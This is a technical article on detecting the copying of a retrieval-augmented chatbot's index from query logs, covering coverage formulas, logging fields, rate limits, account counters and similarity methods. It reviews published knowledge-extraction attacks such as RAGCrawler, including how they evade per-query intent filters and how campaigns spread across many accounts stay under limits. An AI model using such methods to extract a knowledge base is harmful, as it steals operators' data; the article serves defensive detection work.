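# Detecting the enumeration of a retrieval index from query logs

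## Retrieval indexes, enumeration and what the logs record

A retrieval index is a searchable store of text passages. Search engines have long relied on these indexes, and many chatbots now do too. When a user asks a chatbot a question, software fetches the passages that best match it, and a language model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Companies run RAG systems over product manuals, support tickets, medical literature and internal email, and these collections often took years and money to assemble.

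Each answer reveals a little of the collection, so someone with ordinary access can build up a copy by sending many queries and saving the results, through one account or many. The operator of the index cannot simply block these queries, because a query sent to copy the index may be identical to one sent out of interest. However, the operator can use the query log to work out how many queries each account sends, how much of the index the answers have drawn on, how similar the queries are and which accounts seem to share an owner.

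In an invented example, a service's index holds 1,000,000 passages, each query returns 10 of them, and 100,000 accounts have access. If no two queries returned the same passage, 100,000 queries would retrieve the whole index. That is one query from every account, or 274 a day from a single account for a year. In practice, different queries return some of the same passages, so copying the whole index would take more queries than this.

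### How a query becomes an answer

The operator first cuts its documents into passages, also called chunks. A neural network called an embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The operator computes these lists once and stores them. When a query arrives, the same model embeds it, and the software compares the result with the stored lists.

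The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, a query at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 to a passage at (0.8, 0.6), 0.6 to a passage at (1, 0) and −0.8 to a passage at (0, −1). A system that returns the best two would return the first two passages. In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write D_k(q) for the k documents in the collection D with the highest similarity to the query q. These are the "top-k" of the search literature, and k is 10 in the invented service.

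Ranking alone sets no minimum similarity, so a plain top-k system set to return ten passages will do so even for a string of random words. Some operators add a minimum, one of the defences that Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) test in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. This threshold blocks strange queries but sometimes withholds a moderately relevant passage from an honest user.

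The software then places the passages and the query in one prompt, with an instruction to answer from the passages, and the language model writes the reply. Many services add steps that complicate the log. A model may rewrite the query before the search, so the system embeds different text from what the user typed. The system may also search with several paraphrases of the query (three, in the set-up of Yao and colleagues), pool the results and re-rank them. One user message then produces several searches, and some of the passages they find never reach the prompt.

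### Enumeration and its neighbours

Enumeration is systematic querying meant to recover a large share of an index. The attacker's goal has a simple form. If the attacker sends B queries, and D_k(q₁) to D_k(q_B) are the sets of passages they retrieve, the attacker wants to maximise

coverage = |D_k(q₁) ∪ D_k(q₂) ∪ … ∪ D_k(q_B)| ÷ |D|

The bars count passages, and the union counts each passage once, however many times queries return it. MITRE, a US non-profit, lists collecting data from a RAG database as a technique in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It notes that the data can include most of an organisation's internal documents, and grades the technique "Demonstrated", one step below the grade for techniques seen in real incidents.

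Membership inference has the narrower aim of learning whether one particular document is in the collection. That can do harm by itself, for instance when the collection holds the records of patients with a single disease. Because the queries all concern one document, they barely increase coverage, and a detector based on coverage will miss them. The term also has an older meaning, which MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* uses: testing whether a text was part of a model's training data.

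In distillation, someone collects a model's answers to many prompts and trains another model on them, so that the new model acquires some of the first one's abilities. Qi and colleagues class this as model extraction, separate from the theft of a knowledge base. Most measured evidence on detecting coordinated accounts comes from companies and researchers watching for distillation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) counts among seven areas of harm. Some of the methods also apply to retrieval indexes, but their error rates may be different there.

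Ordinary heavy use differs from enumeration in purpose, which logs don't record. A support agent working through tickets all day may well send more queries than a patient copier. Detection therefore depends on the two leaving different traces in the logs. There is some reason to expect that they will, because the support agent returns to the same popular passages whenever customers have the same problem, while a copier gains nothing from retrieving a passage it already holds. The attack software that Yao and colleagues built therefore discards candidate queries that too closely resemble earlier ones.

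### Judging one query at a time

The most obvious defence is a filter that reads each query before the search runs. In the version that Qi and colleagues describe, the system asks a language model, without giving it examples, whether the query's intent is malicious, and rejects the query if the model answers yes.

Such a filter works against crude attacks because they openly command the model to repeat whatever it finds. Qi and colleagues divide a typical extraction query into this command, which is easy to recognise, and a part that steers the search towards some region of the index. Models trained to refuse such commands can also stop these attacks. When Yao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, RAGThief, an older attack of this kind, obtained nothing from any of four collections.

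An attacker can leave the command out. Yao and colleagues' own attack, RAGCrawler, asks ordinary questions and gathers facts from the answers. It keeps a running map of what the answers have revealed, looks for gaps and asks about them. In their example, a paid support assistant has given the fixes for two known faults but not for a third, so the attack asks how to fix the third, as any customer might. The attack reached about two-thirds of each test collection on average, and an LLM-based intent detector flagged 1.07% of its queries. The researchers conclude that the malicious pattern is "an emergent property of the entire interaction sequence" rather than of any single query.

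A thought experiment supports that conclusion better than the number does. If a thousand unconnected customers had each sent one of the thousand queries in such a campaign, nobody would have copied anything. Yet a filter that sees only the text of one query at a time would have to give the same thousand results in both cases, because its inputs are identical. A better language model would not help, because the filter would still lack the information that separates the two cases, which is who sent which earlier queries.

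The 1.07% is weaker evidence than it looks. Yao and colleagues describe the detector in one sentence, without naming the model behind it or reporting how often it flags legitimate queries, and the meaning of the result depends on that second figure. At 1.07%, a campaign of 1,000 queries would collect about eleven flags. If the detector flags one legitimate query in a thousand, a legitimate account with as many queries would collect about one, and an operator could see the difference just by counting flags per account. If it flags one in a hundred, the legitimate account would collect about ten, too close to eleven to tell the two apart. Even in the first case, the operator has to add up flags over an account's history rather than judge each query alone.

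Stateful detection compares a query with earlier ones, so it requires a record of past queries. Yao and colleagues describe one family of these methods, query provenance analysis, as promising, but leave testing it to later work.

### What the operator needs to record

The table lists the useful fields, and its last column compares them with the record that OpenTelemetry defines for a retrieval. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data software emits about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to language models and searches of an index. A "span" is the record of one such operation. "Opt-in" means the field stays empty unless a developer switches it on.

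| Field | What it makes possible | OpenTelemetry's retrieval span |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Query rates, windows, accounts that are active in step | Present, as on every span |
| Account | Volume and coverage for each account | No field |
| Network attributes, such as the user's address | Account linkage | No field; only the server's address |
| Payment attributes | Account linkage | No field |
| Query text or embedding | Near-duplicate queries, spread of topics | Text opt-in; no field for the embedding |
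| Identifiers of retrieved passages | Coverage | Opt-in |
| Similarity scores | Signs of queries that fit the index badly | Opt-in, together with the identifiers |
| What the user finally saw | An estimate of what actually left the service | Opt-in, on the separate span for the model's answer |

The passage identifiers need the most care. They have to stay stable, because if an operator splits its documents differently and renumbers the passages, every account's measured coverage will drop to zero. Where the system combines results from several searches, the log should also separate the passages that reached the prompt from those discarded in re-ranking, or it will overstate what the user could have learned.

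Even the passages in the prompt are only an upper limit on what the user received, because the model may summarise them, use two of the ten, or refuse to answer. Yao and colleagues count a refusal as an empty result when they measure coverage, and an operator can do the same only if it has logged the reply. When a search tool displays the passages directly, the user receives all of them.

Top-k ranking returns passages even when none matches the query well, so scores are useful for identifying poor matches. Qi and colleagues observe that many attacks favour varied queries over meaningful ones, so their queries tend to match the retrieved passages poorly. A long run of queries from one account with low top scores is therefore worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of enumeration. A newcomer who does not know what the index contains will also produce such a run, and attacks that use natural-sounding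 questions, like RAGCrawler's, should not.

Logging embeddings instead of query text lets the operator compare queries by meaning without keeping their wording. Only embeddings from the same model are comparable, so those logged before a change of model cannot be compared with those logged after it. Dropping the wording also does not make the log anonymous, because embeddings are designed to preserve meaning, which is often the sensitive part of a query.

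With the passage identifiers, the operator of an index can also calculate coverage, the share of the index that an account has retrieved. The operator knows the total, 1,000,000 passages in the invented service, and can see from the logs exactly which passages each account has retrieved. A company watching for distillation cannot calculate an equivalent share. It has prompts, answers and account data, but its model answers from its weights, and no log lists which abilities a prompt drew on or how many remain uncopied. An attacker on an index cannot calculate coverage exactly either. In Yao and colleagues' set-up, the service reveals neither identifiers nor scores, so RAGCrawler builds a map of the answers to estimate the coverage that the operator could calculate from its logs.

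This advantage can be lost when a chatbot's owner rents its search from another firm. The search firm sees the passages but receives all the queries under one customer's name. The chatbot's owner knows the individual accounts but may not have stored the passages' identifiers. Linking passages to accounts then requires joining the two firms' records. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a conversation identifier, but they put it on the span for the model's answer, not the one for the retrieval, and it identifies a conversation rather than an account.

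### What standards and products record by default

An operator who installs standard monitoring and keeps the default settings will probably not be able to compute coverage. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, a default retrieval span can record the search, its data source and the value of k, but it omits the query and the passages. It also omits accounts and payments unless the operator adds its own fields for them.

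The conventions are also unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and on 21 August they were still marked as in development, with no official release (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026). Products built on them vary in how much they capture automatically. TruLens, a tool for tracing and evaluating language-model applications, emits retrieval spans automatically for a few supported frameworks. A developer who instruments an application by hand specifies which function arguments and return values go into which field, according to the tool's documentation, *Semantic Conventions*.

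Monitoring systems often sample, keeping only a fraction of their spans. This is harmless for measuring average response times, but it makes counts of distinct passages far too low, which is easy to overlook. If the invented service kept one span in a hundred, an account that had made 2,000 queries and retrieved 20,000 different passages would appear in the log with about 20 queries and 200 passages. Logs used for detection therefore need to bypass sampling. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for this where an application supplies its own routine for storing prompts and answers. They recommend running that routine whether or not the system keeps the span.

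Security guidance recommends more logging than this, but in less specific terms. MITRE's catalogue recommends recording the inputs and outputs of deployed models and, for AI agents, their intermediate steps, data access and tool use. An operator of a plain RAG chatbot could follow that advice fully by storing questions and answers, without recording which passages were retrieved. The recommendation for agents comes closer to covering passages, since retrieval is a form of data access.

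The other common reference is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP (2026) presents it as a guide to the most critical risks, with attack scenarios and mitigations, rather than a log format. None of the ten categories listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* is named for enumeration, but enumeration touches at least three of them: sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption, and vector and embedding weaknesses. Cobalt's *Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a security company's commentary on the 2025 version of the last category, includes monitoring of data retrieval among the mitigations.

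### What logging costs

OpenTelemetry's conventions justify the default by describing prompts and answers as sensitive and often large, and by citing storage costs, regulation and the need to give some staff access to operational data and others access to user data. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, they recommend storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the span.

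The storage argument applies more to some fields than to others. Suppose each of the 100,000 accounts sends ten queries a day, for a total of a million. Ten passage identifiers per query, at 8 bytes each, take 80 megabytes a day. An embedding of 768 numbers, a common size, takes about 3 kilobytes per query, or about 3 gigabytes a day. Coverage, the statistic peculiar to retrieval indexes, is computed from the passage identifiers, which are among the smallest fields in the log.

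Retention limits are a bigger problem. Many operators delete query logs after a fixed period, by policy or by law, and no statistic computed from the logs can cover a longer period. If an account in the invented service sends 100 queries a day, 30 days of logs can show it retrieving at most 30,000 passages, or 3% of the index. Over a full year, the same account could have retrieved up to 365,000. The operator could delete the query text on schedule and keep only a running set of passage identifiers for each account. This would preserve the long-term count, but it would also preserve a record of what each account retrieved, which in a medical index may reveal a diagnosis as plainly as the queries would have.

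Some business customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the operator agrees not to store their prompts or outputs, so stateful detection has little data to use. The operator might still update a few counters in memory as each query arrives and discard the rest, if the contract allows it. Otherwise, stateful detection can't cover these accounts, and the operator should know what share of traffic comes from them before trusting any figure for the whole service.

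The log itself also needs protection. A table that joins names, payment details, network addresses, questions and passages reveals more than any of its parts, and anyone who stole it would learn about the users as well as the index.

A detector can reveal what users searched for even when the log stays secure. Suppose the invented service blocks any query that closely resembles one sent by a different account in the past day. If a user types a guess about a company's merger and the service blocks it, the user learns that someone else asked about the same merger. This is membership inference again, with other people's queries as the collection. The argument follows from how such a detector works, and how much would leak in practice depends on how visibly and quickly the service reacts. An operator can reduce the leak by acting on accounts instead of single queries and by waiting before acting.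 But at 100 queries a day, someone enumerating the index could extract up to 7,000 more passages during a week's wait.

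## Query volume and the share of the index reached

The simplest statistic in a query log is the number of queries an account sends in a given time window. Most services already keep these counts to prevent overload. The length of the window affects what the counts can be used to detect.

### Counting queries by the minute, hour, day and month

Suppose the invented service finds that its busiest legitimate accounts send at most 20 queries in a minute, 60 in an hour, 150 in a day and 600 in a month. The service could use any of these figures as a limit. The table shows what an account could still do under each one.

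| Window | Limit | Highest rate an account could keep up | Passages it could retrieve before reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 20 queries | 28,800 queries a day | 200 |
| Hour | 60 queries | 1,440 queries a day | 600 |
| Day | 150 queries | 150 queries a day | 1,500 |
| Month | 600 queries | 20 queries a day | 6,000 |

The minute limit stops a fast script almost immediately, but an account that stays just below it could retrieve up to 288,000 passages a day, more than a quarter of the index. The month limit would hold that account to an average of 20 queries a day. The average can be that low over a month because people search in bursts. Someone may rephrase a question five times in a minute and then not search again until the next day. But a fast script could retrieve 6,000 passages before it reached the month limit, so the operator needs short windows as well.

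Researchers working on computer worms faced the same problem twenty years ago. A worm spreads by contacting other machines, so defenders look for computers that contact too many. *A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment* (Sekar, Xie and colleagues, 2006) argues that simple thresholds either miss slow attacks or raise very many false alarms, and proposes measuring contacts over several window lengths at once.

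A daily count that resets at midnight lets an account send 150 queries just before midnight and another 150 just after. Adding up the last 24 hourly counts largely closes that gap. The operator should also count the passages returned. Wu (2026) points out in *FactGate*, a paper on a system that controls how much data AI agents can take from a company's databases, that a query count ignores the size of the answer. If an interface lets callers choose k, one request for 100 passages can return as much as ten requests for 10 passages each.

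None of these limits works against a campaign with enough accounts. The number of accounts needed depends on how many queries it takes to copy the index.

### How many queries a copy takes

Suppose each query returned k passages drawn at random from the N in the index. Any given passage would then have a chance of k/N of appearing in one query's results, and a chance of 1 − k/N of not appearing. The chance that n independent queries all miss it is (1 − k/N)^n. The same holds for every passage, so on average the queries reach this share of the index:

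expected coverage = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

In the invented service, k/N is 10/1,000,000. The first 1,000 queries would return about 9,950 different passages, close to the maximum of 10,000. Later queries would return more and more repeats.

Solving the formula for n gives roughly (N/k) × ln(1/(1 − c)) queries to reach a coverage of c. Reaching half the index takes about 69,300 queries, 70% about 120,400, and 90% about 230,300. Retrieving every passage would take about 1.4 million queries on average. If results never overlapped, reaching 70% would take only 70,000.

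If 1,000 accounts split the 120,400 queries evenly over 30 days, each account sends about four a day. That is far below every limit in the table, and any limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop the average customer, who sends ten. Each account collects about 1,200 passages over the month, or 0.12% of the index. The campaign's total would not stand out either, since it adds about 4,000 queries a day to a service that handles a million.

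### What extraction attacks have reached in tests

An attacker cannot send queries that return random passages, as the formula assumes. Yao and colleagues built indexes of 1,000 documents from each of four collections, set k to 10, and gave each attack 1,000 queries. For these indexes, the formula predicts 63% coverage after 100 queries and more than 99.9% after 1,000. After 1,000 queries, RAGCrawler had reached 66.8% on average. IKEA, an earlier attack that also asks harmless-looking questions, had reached 46.1%, and RAGThief had reached 9.6%.

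Part of the shortfall comes from refusals, which count as empty results. Their effect is largest for RAGThief, whose average would be 12.9% if GPT-4o-mini were excluded. Refusals explain much less of RAGCrawler's shortfall, since it also fell far below the formula's prediction with models that refuse less.

The researchers also measured how many queries RAGCrawler needed to reach a given coverage, with a cap of 5,000.

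| Collection of 1,000 documents | Queries to reach 50% | Queries to reach 70% | Queries to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws (from the formula) | 69 | 120 | 230 |
| Healthcare (patients' questions with answers) | 209 | 568 | 2,434 |
| NFCorpus (medical texts) | 200 | 595 | 1,753 |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 457 | 1,163 | 3,330 |
| TREC-COVID (papers on COVID-19) | 1,107 | 4,040 | Not reached |

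To reach 70%, RAGCrawler needed between 5 and 34 times as many queries as random draws would have. RAGThief did not reach 70% on any collection, and IKEA reached it only on Healthcare, after 1,231 queries. IKEA took 212 queries to reach 50% on Healthcare, almost the same as RAGCrawler. Part of that collection was apparently easy to retrieve, and the two attacks differed in how they performed on the rest.

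*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer run of another attack, on a system that returns five passages per query. Coverage was 30.4% after 500 queries, 47.0% after 1,000, 62.7% after 2,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. The last thousand queries added only 1.5 percentage points. The run appears to use the full NFCorpus, which has 3,633 documents in the paper's version. If so, random draws would have reached 47% in about 460 queries and 83.7% in about 1,320, so the attack needed about twice as many queries as random draws to reach 47% and between four and five times as many to reach 83.7%. RAGCrawler also falls further behind random draws as coverage rises, on every collection in the table.

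These results make the invented campaign look harder. If the factors of 5 to 34 held for an index of 1,000,000 passages, reaching 70% would take between about 570,000 and 4.1 million queries. With 1,000 accounts and 30 days, each account would have to send between 19 and 135 queries a day. At 19 a day, an account would send 570 queries in 30 days, just under the monthly limit of 600. At 135 a day, it would reach that limit on the fifth day, so the attacker would need more accounts or more time.

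That extrapolation is rough, because almost all the evidence comes from small indexes. Yao and colleagues tested indexes of at most 2,000 documents. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026), which tests a defence, uses 500 passages per system and allows up to 1,500 attempts. In a large index, popular passages could make up an even greater share of the results, or the number of topics could make new passages easier to find. I would not rely on the factor of 34, or even the factor of 5, as protection.

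The operator can partly control the speed of extraction through k. On TREC-COVID, RAGCrawler's coverage after 1,000 queries rose from about 28% with k at 5 to over 60% with k at 20. Quadrupling the passages returned per query only roughly doubled coverage, because the attack had often already retrieved the extra passages. Lowering k therefore slows a copier by less than the formula suggests, and it may give honest users worse answers.

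### Why results overlap

Queries retrieve overlapping sets of passages partly because the queries resemble one another. Qi and colleagues measure this overlap by dividing the number of distinct passages an attack retrieves by the total number returned, including repeats. Across six attacks and four collections, the average ranged from 11.7% to 60.9%. The attack with the lowest share used a language model to write queries from the same prompt each time, which made them too similar. Strings of random words reached only 20.3%. They did not resemble natural text, and the search kept matching them to the same passages.

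The share of the index that queries reach also depends on the index itself. In a space of several hundred dimensions, some passages, called hubs, lie close to a great many queries, while others are almost never among the closest ten. *HypRAG* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 6,980 ordinary queries each retrieved 10 passages from a set of 100,000 web passages. With the worst embedding model, the queries missed 97.45% of the passages, whereas the same number of random draws would have missed about half.

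Other systems spread their results much more evenly. *MINER* (2026), a study of image search, sent 8,231 queries to a collection of 3,248 images. Each image would have appeared about 25 times if the results had been spread evenly. The most popular image appeared 212 times and 1.6% never appeared, whereas random draws would almost certainly have reached every image. The two studies differ enough that an operator should measure how evenly results are spread across its own index.

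Changing the embedding model can also change which documents an attack finds. When Yao and colleagues replaced the embedding model in their test system but kept the same documents, RAGCrawler's coverage of TREC-COVID rose from 49.4% to 76.5%, while its coverage of Healthcare fell from 80.7% to 72.8%.

The formula extends easily to uneven retrieval. If passage i has a chance pᵢ of appearing in one query's results, then

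expected coverage = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

where the sum runs over all passages. For a fixed k, this is highest when every pᵢ is equal, so uneven retrieval always slows independent queries down. Suppose that in the invented service 10% of the passages account for 90% of the results. After 120,400 queries that follow this pattern, coverage would be about 21% instead of 70%. Reaching 70% would take about 990,000 queries, eight times as many as with even draws.

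### Counters for accounts and groups

Ordinary users follow this uneven pattern without trying to escape it. A copier has to escape it to finish the job, and this gives the operator something to measure. From stored passage identifiers, the operator can compute four counters:

- Distinct passages: the number of different passages an account has retrieved in the window. Dividing it by N gives the account's coverage.
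- New passages per query: how many passages in each result the account had not retrieved before, averaged over its recent queries. The maximum is k.
- Reach into rare passages: the share of the account's distinct passages that few other accounts have retrieved.
- Union: the number of different passages that a group of accounts has retrieved between them.

The next table shows these counters for two groups in the invented service. Both groups have 1,000 accounts that send 120 queries each. The first group follows general demand, so 90% of its results come from the popular tenth of the index. The second draws evenly from the whole index, as an ideal copier would. "Rare" means outside the popular tenth.

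| Counter | Accounts that follow demand | Accounts that draw evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct passages per account | 1,194 | 1,199 |
| New passages per query | 9.95 | 9.99 |
| Rare passages, as a share of the account's distinct passages | 10% | 90% |
| Union, as a share of the index | 21% | 70% |

At this volume, the first two counters are useless because 120 queries on almost any mixture of topics will return few repeats from an index of 1,000,000 passages. The third and fourth counters separate the groups clearly, and the third does so for each account on its own, before the operator has linked any accounts.

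Attacks and honest use will not separate so neatly in real traffic. Real attacks keep retrieving popular passages, as their low coverage shows, so rare passages should make up well below 90% of what they retrieve. An honest user with an obscure speciality will retrieve mostly rare passages. But honest users also return to the same subjects, which should make the first two counters more useful than the table suggests. Yao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues all measured attacks rather than ordinary customers, so their results can't show how much the two groups differ.

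The number of new passages per query also depends heavily on the size of the index. Zhang and colleagues sent the same 200 queries to several collections, with five passages returned per query. Each query found on average fewer than two new documents in NFCorpus and more than four in a collection of 577,401 company emails. However, the queries covered about 10% of NFCorpus and only 0.15% of the emails. A high rate of new passages therefore shows that an account is not repeating itself, but doesn't establish that it has copied much of the index.

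The operator should use logs from an earlier period to work out which passages are rarely retrieved, or at least exclude the account under examination. Otherwise, a large campaign will make rare passages look popular by retrieving them.

Recording exactly which passages an account has retrieved takes one bit per passage, which comes to a manageable 125 kilobytes per account, or 12.5 gigabytes for all 100,000. HyperLogLog needs far less storage. It converts each passage identifier into a random-looking string of bits and records the longest run of zeros seen at the start of any string. Long runs are rare, so a long one suggests that the method has processed many different identifiers. A repeated identifier produces the same string, so it doesn't change the recorded maximum.

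A single run of zeros gives a poor estimate, so HyperLogLog divides the identifiers among many registers and combines their results. With 2,048 registers, it needs about 1.5 kilobytes per account and has a typical error of 2.3%. To combine two accounts, the operator takes the larger value in each pair of registers. The result is the same as if one account had sent all the queries, so the estimate doesn't count shared passages twice. The operator can combine daily records into monthly ones in the same way.

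These estimates are far too coarse to measure new passages per query, because an error of 2.3% on a union of 700,000 passages is about 16,000 passages. The registers also don't record which passages an account retrieved, so the operator needs a second set of registers that counts only rare passages. It would be sensible to keep estimates for every account and exact records for those under investigation.

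Exact records are also possible on a larger scale, as Wu kept exact counts with ten million facts on record. However, FactGate checks each answer against the history before releasing it, and its queries take 22 to 144 times as long as direct ones. A detector that reads the logs afterwards would not delay answers.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In *A Data-Centric Approach to Insider Attack Detection in Database Systems*, Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues (2010) try to catch employees who misuse their access. Their detector examines the data a query returns rather than the query's wording, because similar queries can return very different data. For example, they point out that a search for products that cost exactly 100 and weigh more than 80 looks almost the same as one for products that cost more than 100 and weigh exactly 80, but the results are completely different. The detector summarises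 each result with statistics such as the average and maximum of each column, and flags results that differ too much from normal ones.

The researchers tested their detection methods on a university's graduate admissions database, using harvesting queries they made by slightly altering real ones. Their better method detected 87% of these queries in most settings, while detectors based on the query's wording found at most 26%. In those settings, it also flagged between 15% and 26% of normal queries, which the researchers consider too many. At that rate, someone who sends ten normal queries a day would cause about two false alarms daily.

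The detector from Mathew and colleagues keeps no running total, so an insider could collect a large part of the database through a long series of queries with normal-looking results. They argue that an insider would gain little from evasion because it requires such queries, but this is reasonable only for a single query. Coverage fills this gap by adding up the results across queries.

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) measures the combined coverage of a user's queries, but for attackers who copy a model rather than an index. Its monitor works with decision trees, which sort inputs into regions through a series of yes-or-no tests. For each region, the monitor records the lowest and highest values the user has tried for each input, and these ranges form a box. It then adds up the volumes of the boxes, weighted by how common each type of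 answer is, to measure how much of the model the user has explored.

The monitor can also search for users who may be working together. It starts with the user who has reached the most of the index, then repeatedly adds the user who most increases the group's combined share. In a simulation with ten attackers who each sent 1,000 queries, the top attacker had reached 28% of the index, the best three together 51%, and the best five 69%. The combined share grew more slowly than the number of attackers because they had reached some of the same parts of the index.

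This is the closest precursor of a union across accounts, but its figures should not be applied to retrieval indexes. All ten users in the simulation were attackers, so it does not measure how much honest users would cover. The boxes are also cruder than passage counts, because two queries at opposite corners of a region would mark the whole region as explored, whereas an index's log records each passage separately.

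Wu's FactGate applies the same principle to AI agents that query databases. Each approved task has a budget of distinct facts, and an exact repeat of a query does not count against it. An agent that passes work to other agents shares its budget with them, so splitting the task does not increase the total. An operator would like to set a shared budget for linked accounts in the same way, but has to work out which accounts are linked, whereas in FactGate the links between agents are known from the start.

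A query budget can also be set per document instead of per user. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy methods for RAG, describes MURAG, a system that stops using a document once queries have drawn on it a set number of times. This limits what repeated questions can reveal about one document, but it would do little against enumeration, because a copier needs each passage only once. In the campaign of 120,400 random draws, the average passage appears 1.2 times. Popular documents would reach their limit first, through honest use, while rarely retrieved ones stayed available to the copier.

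### Where coverage falls short

Coverage of the whole index is a poor indicator of the theft of a small, valuable part of it. Suppose 5,000 of the invented service's passages describe one expensive product. A copier whose queries returned random passages from that part alone would need about 600 queries to get 70% of it, which is only 0.35% of the index. The operator can calculate coverage separately for each product, source or topic. But checking 200 topics creates 200 chances of a false alarm for every account, and a support agent for that product may need most of those passages for ordinary work.

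Coverage is also a poor guide to how useful the stolen material is. Yao and colleagues built a substitute chatbot from what each attack had obtained and gave it test questions. On SciDocs, IKEA reached 51.3% of the documents, but its substitute answered only 1.8% of the questions. RAGThief reached only 5.3% of the documents, yet its substitute answered 4.9%. RAGCrawler reached 66.1%, and its substitute answered 38.1%. The researchers attribute IKEA's poor result to its concentration on a limited region, though its material might still have been useful to someone who wanted only that region.

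If the operator clears its records each time the index changes, a copier can take a modest share of every version without coming near a limit. Wu accepts this weakness in FactGate, where each new version of the data gets a new budget and the people who approve tasks have to control the total. The operator of an index should keep its records for unchanged passages and remove deleted passages from both the account's total and N.

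Changes to the index also hinder a copier by making the copy out of date. Jayapandian, Noble and colleagues (2004), in *Using Delay to Defend Against Database Extraction*, propose slowing queries that return a large part of a database. They show that, under reasonable assumptions about how fast the data change, a copier will never have a complete, up-to-date copy.

Replacing passages in an index limits how much of the current index a copier can hold. Suppose a copier's random draws return a fraction r of the index each day, and the operator replaces a fraction d of it each day. If the copier holds a fraction c of the current index, it gains r(1 − c) and loses dc each day, so its coverage settles where the two are equal, at r/(r + d). An account that sends 100 queries a day in the invented service has an r of 0.1%. If the operator also replaces 0.1% of the passages each day, the account will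 never hold more than about half of the current index. Ten such accounts together could reach 91%. Replacement gives almost no protection to an index that hardly changes, such as one of old case law.

The hardest problem is choosing which accounts to combine when measuring how much of the index they have reached together. Combining all accounts is pointless, because honest traffic in the invented service would reach about 97% of the index within three days. Searching for the group with the highest coverage, as Kesarwani and colleagues do, is also unsafe with 100,000 accounts. A thousand honest accounts that each send 600 queries a month would together reach about 54% of the index, so the search would pick out busy accounts like these whether or not anyone was copying the index.

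The operator has to find the group by something other than its coverage, such as shared payment details or similar queries, and calculate its coverage afterwards. It can then compare the group's coverage with that of many random sets of unrelated accounts with the same total number of queries. This comparison would be meaningless if the operator had chosen the group for its coverage.

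## Measuring similarity between queries

An operator has to pick out a suspicious group of accounts before it calculates their combined coverage, and one way to find them is to look for similar queries. Anyone who copies an index needs thousands of queries and will probably write a program to produce them. These programs often fill in a template, so the queries look alike even when a thousand accounts send them.

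### From one query to a cluster

Suppose one account in the invented service asks "What is the warranty period for model X200?" and another account asks the same about model X310. A detector that compares queries would work through five steps:

1. Normalise the text by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation and extra spaces, and replacing look-alike characters with a standard one.
2. Compute a short summary of the text, either a fingerprint made from its words or an embedding.
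3. Look up the most similar summaries among recent queries from all accounts.
4. Count the near-duplicates within the window, and the accounts that sent them.
5. Join near-duplicates into clusters, so that an investigator sees one pattern instead of thousands of pairs.

If the operator normalises queries by replacing every product code with the same marker, the two warranty questions become identical, and an exact match will find every other query from the template. But the detector can then no longer tell a customer who asks about one product ten times from a program that asks about ten products. Keeping both the original and the normalised text avoids this.

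Where a model rewrites queries before the search, comparing what users typed is safer than comparing the rewritten versions. Rewriting makes paraphrases easier to match, but it also makes unrelated customers look more alike, because the same model has worded all their queries.

The lookup has to cover all accounts to be useful against a campaign that uses many of them. If 1,000 accounts each send four warranty questions a day, any one query has at most three near-duplicates in its own account's history for that day, which is not unusual, but up to 3,999 in a store shared across accounts.

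Clustering can group unrelated queries together when each one resembles the next. A warranty question about the X200 resembles one about the X310, which resembles a returns question about the X310, and so on, until one cluster holds half the traffic. An operator can prevent this by requiring every query in a cluster to resemble the same central query.

### Fingerprints and embeddings

After normalisation, the first warranty question has eight words and six three-word sequences, from "what is the" to "for model x200". The second question has the same first five sequences but ends in "for model x310". If A and B are the two sets of sequences, their Jaccard similarity is the number they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both:

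J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B| = 5/7 ≈ 0.71

The result depends on where the code falls in the query. In "does the x200 warranty cover a cracked screen", three of the six sequences contain the code. Changing the code leaves 3 shared sequences out of 9, a similarity of 0.33. A paraphrase of the original question, such as "how long is the guarantee on an x200", has no three-word sequence in common with it, so it scores 0.

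Comparing full sets of sequences is slow, so large systems use MinHash. A hash function turns each sequence into a random-looking number, and the system keeps only the smallest number for each query. Two queries' minimums match exactly when the sequence with the smallest number in their combined set belongs to both. Every sequence in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity. With 128 hash functions, the share of minimums that match estimates a similarity of 0.71 with a typical error of 0.04. Storing the minimums at 4 bytes each takes 512 bytes per query.

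MinHash also speeds up the lookup. The system can divide the 128 numbers into 32 groups of four and compare two queries only if all four numbers agree in at least one group. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − J⁴)^32

which is above 99.9% for a similarity of 0.71, 33% for 0.33 and 0.3% for 0.1. The lookup would therefore find almost every pair of the first warranty template, skip nearly all unrelated queries, and miss two-thirds of the pairs in which the code falls near the middle. Smaller groups would find more of those pairs but would also bring in more unrelated queries.

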